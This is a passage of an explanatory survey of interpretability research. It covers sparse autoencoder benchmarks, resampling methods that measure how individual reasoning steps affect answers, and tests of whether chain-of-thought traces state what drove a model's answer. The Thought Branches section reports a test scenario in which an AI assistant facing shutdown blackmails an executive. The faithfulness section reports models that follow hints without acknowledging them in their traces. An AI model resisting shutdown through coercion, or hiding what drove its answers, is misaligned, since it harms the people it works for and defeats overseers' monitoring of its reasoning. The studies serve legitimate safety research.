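The rise of 0.2 is a better guide to the damage. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about that size was equivalent to undoing most of the training. But the rise is an average, so it doesn't show which tokens are affected. If it all came from one token in 20, the loss on those tokens would rise by 4, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 55. An SAE could leave ordinary prose intact, ruin the model's arithmetic and still score 97.8 per cent. It therefore helps to report all three losses and to check the behaviour itself, such as whether "Seattle" is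 still the top prediction with the SAE in place.

Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't establish that the latents are the model's features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory rebuild every vector perfectly with one active latent by giving each vector its own, but this would explain nothing.

### SAEBench's eight metrics

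Karvonen and colleagues argue that SAE developers have relied too heavily on reconstruction at a given sparsity. They assembled eight metrics and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on the middle layers of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

| Metric | Procedure | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice in the SAE and measure the loss | Reconstruction |
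| Automated interpretability | Have a language model label a latent, then use the label to pick out the texts that activate it | Label |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a known concept on only the few best latents | Concept match |
| Absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter latent is inactive and other latents stand in for it | Concept match |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data where profession and gender coincide, then zero the gender latents and see whether it identifies professions better | Concept match |
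| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zero the latents for one class and see whether only that class's classifier gets worse | Concept match |
| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and see whether the model moves Paris to Japan but still has Parisians speaking French | Use |
| Unlearning | Make biology latents negative and see whether the model fails only biology questions | Use |

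SCR and TPP ablate latents but measure the effect on a separate classifier, without running the rest of the language model. They test whether a few latents isolate a concept, not whether the model uses those latents.

The best SAE often depended on the metric. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, which consists of nested dictionaries trained together. Its first few latents must rebuild the vector on their own, as must each larger group that includes them, which favors general concepts in the early latents. Matryoshka SAEs rebuilt activations slightly worse than the leading designs, but with 40 to 200 latents active, they did best on five of the eight metrics. These included the metrics for disentanglement, the separation of different concepts into different latents.

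Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and the label scores, but it worsened absorption and SCR for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the metrics into a single score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

### The audit of May 2026

A benchmark can rank SAEs only if its metrics are themselves reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six metrics from SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to build. One was sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit had three parts:

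- *Repetition.* Chanin evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between scores was noise.
- *Training.* Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained. Four had very different settings, and another 12 came from four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each.
- *Known answers.* Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and compared the metrics with how well each SAE had recovered those features.

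SCR and TPP were poor measures of SAE quality. With 50 latents ablated, TPP averaged 0.094, and two single measurements had to differ by 0.083 to be reliably distinguishable. For sae-probes with five latents, the average was 0.800 and the necessary difference was 0.008. With 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training continued, although a trained SAE should be better than an untrained one.

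On the artificial data, TPP's rank correlation with feature recovery was −0.03 at its standard setting of ten latents. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. Even at the standard setting, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

The other metrics were poor at detecting small differences. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four Matryoshka variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. Sparse probing tracked feature recovery fairly well but reached its ceiling early. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the SAEs varied widely in how well they recovered features.

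Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable metric tested. Chanin thinks better benchmarks would use more datasets and choose latents reproducibly instead of at random. The audit could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known answers, because both need real language.

SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs had led, so the audit weakens the evidence that these SAEs disentangle concepts better. The other three were RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. The audit didn't cover absorption.

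### Artificial data with known features

The known features in the audit came from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced in *SynthSAEBench*. Each artificial activation is a sum of known directions,

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector and most of the amounts c are zero. There are 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Some features occur only together with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some exclude each other.

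No design recovered the features perfectly. When the researchers used each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best, the best design, again Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions further improved these SAEs' reconstruction but made them even worse at recovering the features.

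Every feature here is a direction, so these failures can't be due to features that aren't directions. They could be due to the SAEs' size, since the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features and had to leave out or mix some of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this realistic because they assume that language models also have more features than any SAE has latents.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle by giving SAEs 3,200 latents for 3,200 features and the correct average number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. About 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions,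 which is more crowded than in SynthSAEBench and probably made recovery harder.

The two papers differ on which SAE design is best. On SynthSAEBench's data, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features worst of the four designs they tried, though their training settings and measure of the match differed from SynthSAEBench's. Both papers report SAEs that reconstructed activations well without recovering the underlying features.

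### Random networks and random dictionaries

For real language models, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. Researchers can instead run the same tests on models with random weights, which should contain no learned features, as Adebayo and colleagues did to test saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge whether each latent was active on marked tokens.

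In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. They scored close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. A random network normally gives a token the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find a latent for the word "said" even though the network has learned nothing about it.

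However, the latents differed in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random networks most latents continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. They stress that their results don't rule out that SAEs find something learned in trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the latents' directions were random and fixed. In another, the directions could move slightly but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the part of the encoder that determines which inputs activate a latent was random and fixed. For a common design with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

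| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-latent probes | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with directions close to random.

Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs did significantly better than the random versions in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-latent probes and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that the random versions match trained SAEs, because it compares the trained SAE with whichever random version did best on each test, and no single version did best on all of them.

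The SAE with directions close to random could also still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with fixed random directions is the cleaner control, and on RAVEL it did much worse than the trained SAE.

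RAVEL's score averages success at changing one attribute with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.53. One random SAE scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance. Similar scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about either trained or random SAEs.

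Both sets of controls undermine the claim that a good average score means the SAE has found features the model learned. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by luck. But narrower claims can still hold. Trained SAEs rebuild activations better than random ones. A label that predicts a latent's activity on new text is accurate even if the latent reflects only the identity of a token, and a latent with high precision and recall on new text matches its concept. None of this establishes that the model uses the latent.

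### Ablating and steering with latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, intervene on one latent by setting its activation to a chosen value α, decoding the result, and adding back the part of the original vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This changes only the amount of the latent's direction in the vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't affect the outcome. Setting α to zero ablates the latent, and a large α *steers* the model, for example towards writing about baseball.

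Ablation tests whether the model's output on a particular input depends on the latent, although a null result can also mean that another latent has absorbed the feature. Steering tests whether later layers respond to the latent's direction, though the strength used may never occur naturally. Karvonen and colleagues add that steering a few latents can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, but removing the concept completely requires finding all of them.

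Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with SAEs to simpler methods. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. The simplest alternative to an SAE was the *difference in means*,

w = (average h in texts with the concept) − (average h in texts without it)

The detection test measured whether a method gave higher scores to texts that contained the concept than to texts that didn't. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response that followed the instruction but ignored the concept got 0.

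| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

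Using example texts to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the SAEs' poor detection came from bad labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automated labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the better-matching latents steered no better, and linear probes were among the best at detection and the worst at steering, so a direction can match a concept closely without being a good way to produce it.

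Jørgensen and Hansen think AxBench underrated SAEs. They labelled latents using the tags people gave their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They removed latents with little apparent effect on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each site. On the larger Gemma model, latents from several sites steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting. Skipping the check on output effects made little difference, so for these latents a good match to a concept usually came with an effect on the output.

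Jørgensen and Hansen tested the latents that best fitted their tags, while AxBench needed a latent for every concept on its list. Their result is good evidence that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept chosen in advance. Simpler labels may also have helped, since prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, as a causal check on labels.

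SAEs have also done poorly in probing comparisons. According to Chanin's summary of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), probes on SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on the original activations, even with few or noisy labels or a shift between training and test data. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so it can't add information about the text. It could help only by making the relevant information easier to find, which should matter most when labels are scarce.

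### Looking for unknown concepts

In all these comparisons, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that looking for known concepts is the wrong use for SAEs. A probe or a difference in means needs examples of a concept before it can find a direction, whereas an SAE can turn up concepts that nobody specified. The paper suggests using SAEs to find unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs or that predict health outcomes in medical data.

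AxBench itself fits this division of labour. Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts from the labels of SAE latents, then found that other methods detected and produced those concepts better than the SAEs did.

SAEs still need testing despite this reply. On artificial data they found mostly common features, while an auditor may be looking for a rare one. Latents from random networks can also have convincing labels, so the researcher should confirm a new concept on fresh text. That may be enough for a claim about the medical data. To show that the concept biases a model, the researcher also has to intervene on the concept's direction inside the model and see whether the biased output changes. A difference in means may work better for this step than the latent that suggested the concept.

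## Measuring which steps of a reasoning trace affect the answer

Researchers can test a feature by its effect on a single next token, but changing one step of a reasoning trace can alter everything the model writes afterwards. In one trace, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was first on course to answer 20, since five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the first of those bits is a zero, and the model reached it after converting the number to decimal. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used this trace and 19 others to develop three methods for finding the sentences that matter most.

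### Sentences as units

Their traces averaged 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. A single token can occasionally decide an answer. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), a model has to name the British head of state, and its answer depends on whether it writes that the current year is 2021 or 2024. But according to the paper, most of the likely alternatives to a token should change only surface features. Selecting tokens the model was uncertain about doesn't solve the problem, because the choice is often between near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's" (*Reasoning Pattern Matters*, 2025). The whole trace is too large a unit to show which step mattered.

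Between these extremes, researchers split traces into sentences or paragraphs. In a sample of 100 traces, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 89.0 per cent of sentences contained only one kind of mental process, compared with 73.2 per cent of paragraphs, but splitting by sentence produced 1.63 times as many units to study. *TRACES* (2026) notes that the literature has no agreed definition of a step and argues that sentences can be too small in mathematics, where one step may take several sentences.

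### Resampling from a sentence

The first method in *Thought Anchors* tests a sentence S by having the model write the rest of the trace many times:

1. Keep the text before S and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Keep the text up to and including S and do the same.
3. From the first group, discard the continuations that begin with a sentence close in meaning to S, as measured by a separate language model.
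4. Compare the final answers of the two groups.

Suppose that 90 of 100 continuations are correct with the sentence and 40 of 100 with a different one. The difference is 0.50, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) ≈ 0.06,

so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. If 75 of the replacements had meant the same as S, only 25 would remain after step 3. With 10 of those 25 correct, the difference would still be 0.50, but its standard error would be 0.10. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable when few different replacements remain, for instance fewer than ten.

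They measure the difference between the two groups with the KL divergence, which in this example is 0.75. If the sentence had lowered the number of correct answers from 90 to 40, the divergence would be 0.55. It is positive either way, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped. It also rises when continuations merely switch from one wrong answer to another. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, therefore prefer a signed measure from reinforcement learning, the *advantage*:

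advantage of S = P(answer after S) − P(answer before S)

The second term covers all continuations, including those that repeat S. In the example with 75 repetitions, it would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775, so the advantage is only 0.125. The two results differ because the model would usually have taken the step anyway. It does much worse without the step, but writing the step down changes the expected outcome only slightly.

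### Which steps matter most

Bogdan and colleagues studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard maths problems. A language model sorted the sentences into categories such as planning, recalling a fact and calculating. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking ("Wait, I made a mistake"), had the largest effects on the answer. Calculations had smaller effects, though they made up a third of all sentences. The pattern was similar in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the same problems.

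An older method stops the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. Calculations matter most by this measure. In the base-16 trace, resampling shows that the sentence that starts the conversion to decimal sharply raises the chance of a correct answer. Forcing an answer at that point misses the effect because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find when a model settles on its answer, excluding problems it could solve without a trace. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and 43 to 68 per cent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs when a fifth of the numbers after that sentence were altered, but in only 61 per cent when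 a fifth of those up to it were altered. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the second test also removed the rest of the trace, where the model might have recovered. The jump shows when the answer becomes available, but the plan that led to it may come much earlier.

Du and colleagues applied resampling to 1,800 responses from each of three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, and to a smaller set with it on. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1. With 50 continuations at each point, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.1, so they looked for jumps in the whole series of estimates instead of testing each step separately. In their test set for the smallest model, only 1.8 per cent of steps were consequential.

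In correct responses, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps most often consequential, along with self-checks when thinking mode was off and calculations when it was on. In incorrect responses, the statement of the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the models sometimes invented a wrong answer at the end. A step's category is still a poor predictor of whether that particular step matters. In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible error in the problem set-up changed nothing, while a similar one about the coordinates of point A raised the chance of the final answer from 52 to 94 per cent. Language models asked to identify the consequential steps by reading the text did better than chance but far worse than measurement noise would have allowed.

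### Attention from later sentences

The other two methods of Bogdan and colleagues use the model's internals. One measures how much attention each sentence receives from later ones. Some attention heads, which they call *receiver heads*, concentrate on largely the same few sentences. Ablating the 512 of 1,920 heads that did this most reduced accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent, while ablating other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. These heads therefore matter more than most, but the experiment doesn't show that the sentences they attend to affect the answer. A sentence's position in the trace also influences how much attention it receives.

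The third method blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how the probabilities of the tokens in each later sentence change. The text stays fixed, which is meant to isolate direct effects. In the base-16 trace, the method linked the decision to recheck "20 bits" to the later discovery that the two answers disagreed, and that discovery to the attempt to explain the disagreement. Its weakness is that models do not normally run with attention to a sentence blocked, so the intervention is out-of-distribution.

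The three methods' results correlate only weakly. Attention from receiver heads had a rank correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's effect on later sentences under resampling. Blocking and resampling correlated at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and also captures indirect effects. But with correlations this low, a sentence's rank under one method is a poor predictor of its rank under another. Plans and expressions of uncertainty matter under both resampling and receiver heads. Self-checks receive much attention from receiver heads, but resampling shows they have little effect on the answer. The model may be attending to checks that only confirmed an earlier conclusion.

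In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also keep the trace fixed, but they delete each sentence in turn and measure how much less likely every later sentence becomes. Their method, AttriCoT, takes about 144 forward passes for a trace of 144 sentences, plus one for each part of the prompt, whereas resampling from every sentence takes 14,400 continuations. AttriCoT beat attention blocking in a deletion test in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the test scores methods on almost exactly what AttriCoT measures. AttriCoT explains why the model was likely to write this exact text, but it can't show whether the model would have reached the same answer with different wording.

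### When the model restates a lost step

Resampling has a different weakness. It can hide a step's effect because the model may write the removed step later. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time when it converts the number to decimal and 40 per cent of the time when it never does. After the researcher removes the sentence that proposes the conversion, the model proposes it again a few sentences later in 80 of 100 continuations. It gets 72 of those 80 right and 8 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. The measured effect is therefore 0.10, although the conversion still raises accuracy by 0.50.

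The content of a removed step can reappear later in the trace, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, remove it repeatedly. They search each new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is close enough, they remove it and resample from that point. The number of rounds the content survives is its *resilience*. They then measure the step's effect using only continuations in which the content never returns.

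Macar and colleagues tested this on a scenario in which a company's AI assistant learns from emails that it will be wiped and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In traces that ended in blackmail, ordinary resampling gave all kinds of sentence roughly equal importance. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects when the comparison used only continuations in which the removed content never reappeared. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared within about one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision. The researchers add that this doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models. The comparison is also harder to interpret than ordinary resampling, because continuations in which a plan never returns may differ from the rest in other ways.

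### Resampled and handwritten text

Many earlier studies tested a step by editing it by hand, for example by replacing "Seattle" with "Portland" in "The Space Needle is in Seattle." A model that has learned where the landmark is would seldom write the edited sentence itself, and may correct it immediately. If the final answer stays the same, that could be because the model corrected the edit, so the original sentence might still matter.

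Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences resampled from the model at the same point in the trace. They inserted expressions of doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into the blackmail traces, using sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model or taken from the same model in a different context. These insertions changed the rate of blackmail little. They also resampled from the chosen point and selected sentences with the intended meaning, which had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

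They also examined the text immediately after each insertion, and repeated the comparison on maths problems:

| Inserted sentence | Ignored (blackmail) | Changed the plan (blackmail) | Ignored (maths) | Changed the plan (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
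| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The models ignored handwritten sentences least often in maths. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Resampling therefore isn't always the stronger intervention, but it avoids text that the model would rarely produce. It can't test a step the model never replaces, because there is no alternative to compare it with.

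### Tracing influence back to the prompt

Knowing which sentences affect the answer doesn't show where their content came from. Ordinary attribution scores the prompt's direct influence on the answer and leaves out its indirect influence through the trace. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed CAGE, a method that includes this indirect influence.

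CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of every earlier sentence, from both the prompt and the trace, on each generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. The sentences and these influences form a graph whose arrows run from earlier sentences to later ones.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes one step before its answer. The step gets 0.8 of its influence from A and 0.2 from B. The answer gets 0.1 directly from A, 0.3 directly from B and 0.6 from the step. The totals are

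A: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58

B: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

Counting only direct influence would make B look three times as important as A. For longer traces, CAGE multiplies the influences along each path and adds up the paths. If the matrix M contains all the direct influences, the total influences are

M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Tang and colleagues apply the same idea to conversations.

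Walker and Ewetz ran deletion tests on the prompt's sentences. They used five attribution methods, each with and without the graph, and two ways of scoring the fall in the output's probability. Adding the graph improved the score in all 40 comparisons on two datasets that require finding information, by an average of 11 per cent, and in all 40 on maths problems, by an average of 16 per cent. The gains varied widely, and in one case the score moved only from 0.185 to 0.184 (lower is better).

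A second test of CAGE inserted irrelevant sentences into maths problems and checked whether the original sentences received roughly equal shares of the influence. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40 per cent. The test assumes that the original sentences matter about equally to the model, which may not be true.

The graph also leaves out negative influences, where a sentence makes a later one less likely. In one of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, a sentence that added up a count lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. CAGE removes negative influences because they made its totals unstable, and results got worse when Walker and Ewetz kept them. The influences on each sentence also have to add up to 1, even when the sentence draws on what the model learned in training. If the model writes "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the graph attributes the whole sentence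 to the earlier text, although "Seattle" came from the weights.

### Influence without a truthful reason

None of these methods tests whether a step truthfully reports why the model chose its answer. In the program that adds ten to every Catalan number it writes down, for example, each entry misstates the number the program used but can still affect the result. If someone changes the 24 in its list to 25, the program subtracts ten and uses 15 instead of 14, so it writes 54 next instead of 52.

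Some sentences in real traces influence the answer without giving a reason for it. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. One of the sentences that pushed it most strongly towards "yes" said only that the question was whether to interview the candidate. For one résumé, that sentence raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. To find out whether a trace omits something that drove the decision, such as the applicant's ethnicity, researchers have to change that factor in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it.

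## Testing whether a reasoning trace states what drove the answer

Suppose a model turns down a job applicant, and its trace gives a lack of experience as the reason. Someone who offers this trace as an explanation could be making any of three claims:

- *Dependence:* the decision depends on the trace. With a different trace, or none, the model might have invited the applicant.
- *Named factors:* the trace names what mattered. If the applicant's ethnicity changed the decision, the trace mentions it.
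- *Prediction:* a reader of the trace can tell what the model would do in related cases, for instance that it would invite the same applicant with five more years of experience.

Each claim can hold without the others. A model's decision may be fixed before it writes a trace that correctly names the reason, in which case changing the trace won't change the decision. Ethnicity may also lead the model to write about a lack of experience, and the decision may then depend on that trace even though it never mentions ethnicity. Researchers have used the word "unfaithful" for failures of each of the three claims, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which claim the test addressed.

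### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran early tests of dependence at Anthropic. Their main model had 175 billion parameters, and its traces on eight multiple-choice tasks averaged only four sentences. They changed the traces in four ways:

1. *Truncation:* cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer immediately.
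2. *Inserted mistakes:* have a language model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, then let the original model continue from there.
3. *Paraphrase:* have a language model reword the beginning of the trace, then let the original model continue.
4. *Filler:* replace the trace with rows of dots.

In one problem, the answer clearly depended on the sentence containing the inserted mistake. In the problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the mistake changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

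How much answers depended on the trace varied widely between tasks. Writing a trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. This dependence was only weakly related to whether the trace improved accuracy. Answers on a logic test depended on the trace more than answers on any other task except algebra, yet the trace raised accuracy on that test by only one percentage point.

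Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model's choice of words probably didn't contain useful hidden information. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the model only needed more computation. That evidence is weaker, because rows of dots are out-of-distribution and the model may not have learned to use them.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the larger model's. A model needs a trace less when it can already answer the question without one.

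Newer reasoning models write far longer traces, but often don't need them for the answer either. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) truncated traces from Qwen3-4B after every sentence. Averaged over four kinds of task, the answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of queries, and it almost never changed when the task was to choose a software tool. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

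For multiple-choice questions, this method records only which option is most probable. If a trace raises the probability of the right option from 0.55 to 0.95, the recorded answer never changes, although the trace has made a mistake nine times less likely. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a score that would register the difference:

score = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

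Here pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 0.69. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, it is 0.12.

A test can also underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning steps if the trace already contains the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two Qwen 2.5 models, stopped after the first step of school maths problems, had the right answer in fewer than 5 per cent of the cases they eventually solved, so they needed the later steps. But when the same models received a finished trace, they tended to copy its answer instead of following the steps. Corrupting a middle step could then make that step look irrelevant. Lanham and colleagues reduced this problem by having the model regenerate the rest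 of the trace after each inserted mistake.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites an evaluation of seven kinds of intervention on reasoning models, in which changes early in the trace did more damage than late ones. This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that models settle on an answer partway through.

### Whether the trace names what mattered

To test whether a trace leaves something out, a researcher needs to know at least one factor that affected the answer, and the usual solution is to introduce one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned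 the order. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises these findings. According to the online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, such a result rules out the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, 25 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces and 39 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged the hint.

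Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same six kinds of hint, in more explicit wording, to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The procedure was:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model moved from another option to the hinted one.
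4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The third step left 10,276 cases with text hints. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to clearer hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

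### Counting the mentions

Such a rate depends on how researchers count. In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions with and without a hint. The model moves to the hinted answer in 300 cases, and 90 of those traces mention the hint, so the mention rate is 90/300, or 30 per cent.

However, a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. Suppose repeated runs suggest that 50 of the 300 answers would have changed without the hint. The hint then caused 250 changes, but nobody knows which ones. If all 90 mentions are among those 250, the rate is 90/250, or 36 per cent. If 50 of the mentions are among the chance changes, it is 40/250, or 16 per cent. If the mentions are spread evenly, it is still 30 per cent.

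The judge makes a further difference. If a more lenient judge finds 150 mentions in the same traces, the possible results are:

| Denominator | Strict judge (90 mentions) | Lenient judge (150 mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 answers that moved | 30% | 50% |
| The 250 that the hint moved | 16–36% | 40–60% |
| All 1,000 questions | 9% | 15% |

The last row instead measures how often a reader will come across an acknowledgement. This rate would be low even for a model that acknowledged every hint it followed, if it seldom followed hints.

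In multiple-choice tests, a model's answer can often change to the hinted option by chance. A model that guessed at random among four options would choose another option without the hint and the hinted one with it in ¾ × ¼ of cases, or about 19 per cent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by using only hard maths problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts. Young reduced chance variation by making the models choose the most probable token at each step. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends that tests allow for variation between runs instead of treating a single run as definitive, since explanations vary too.

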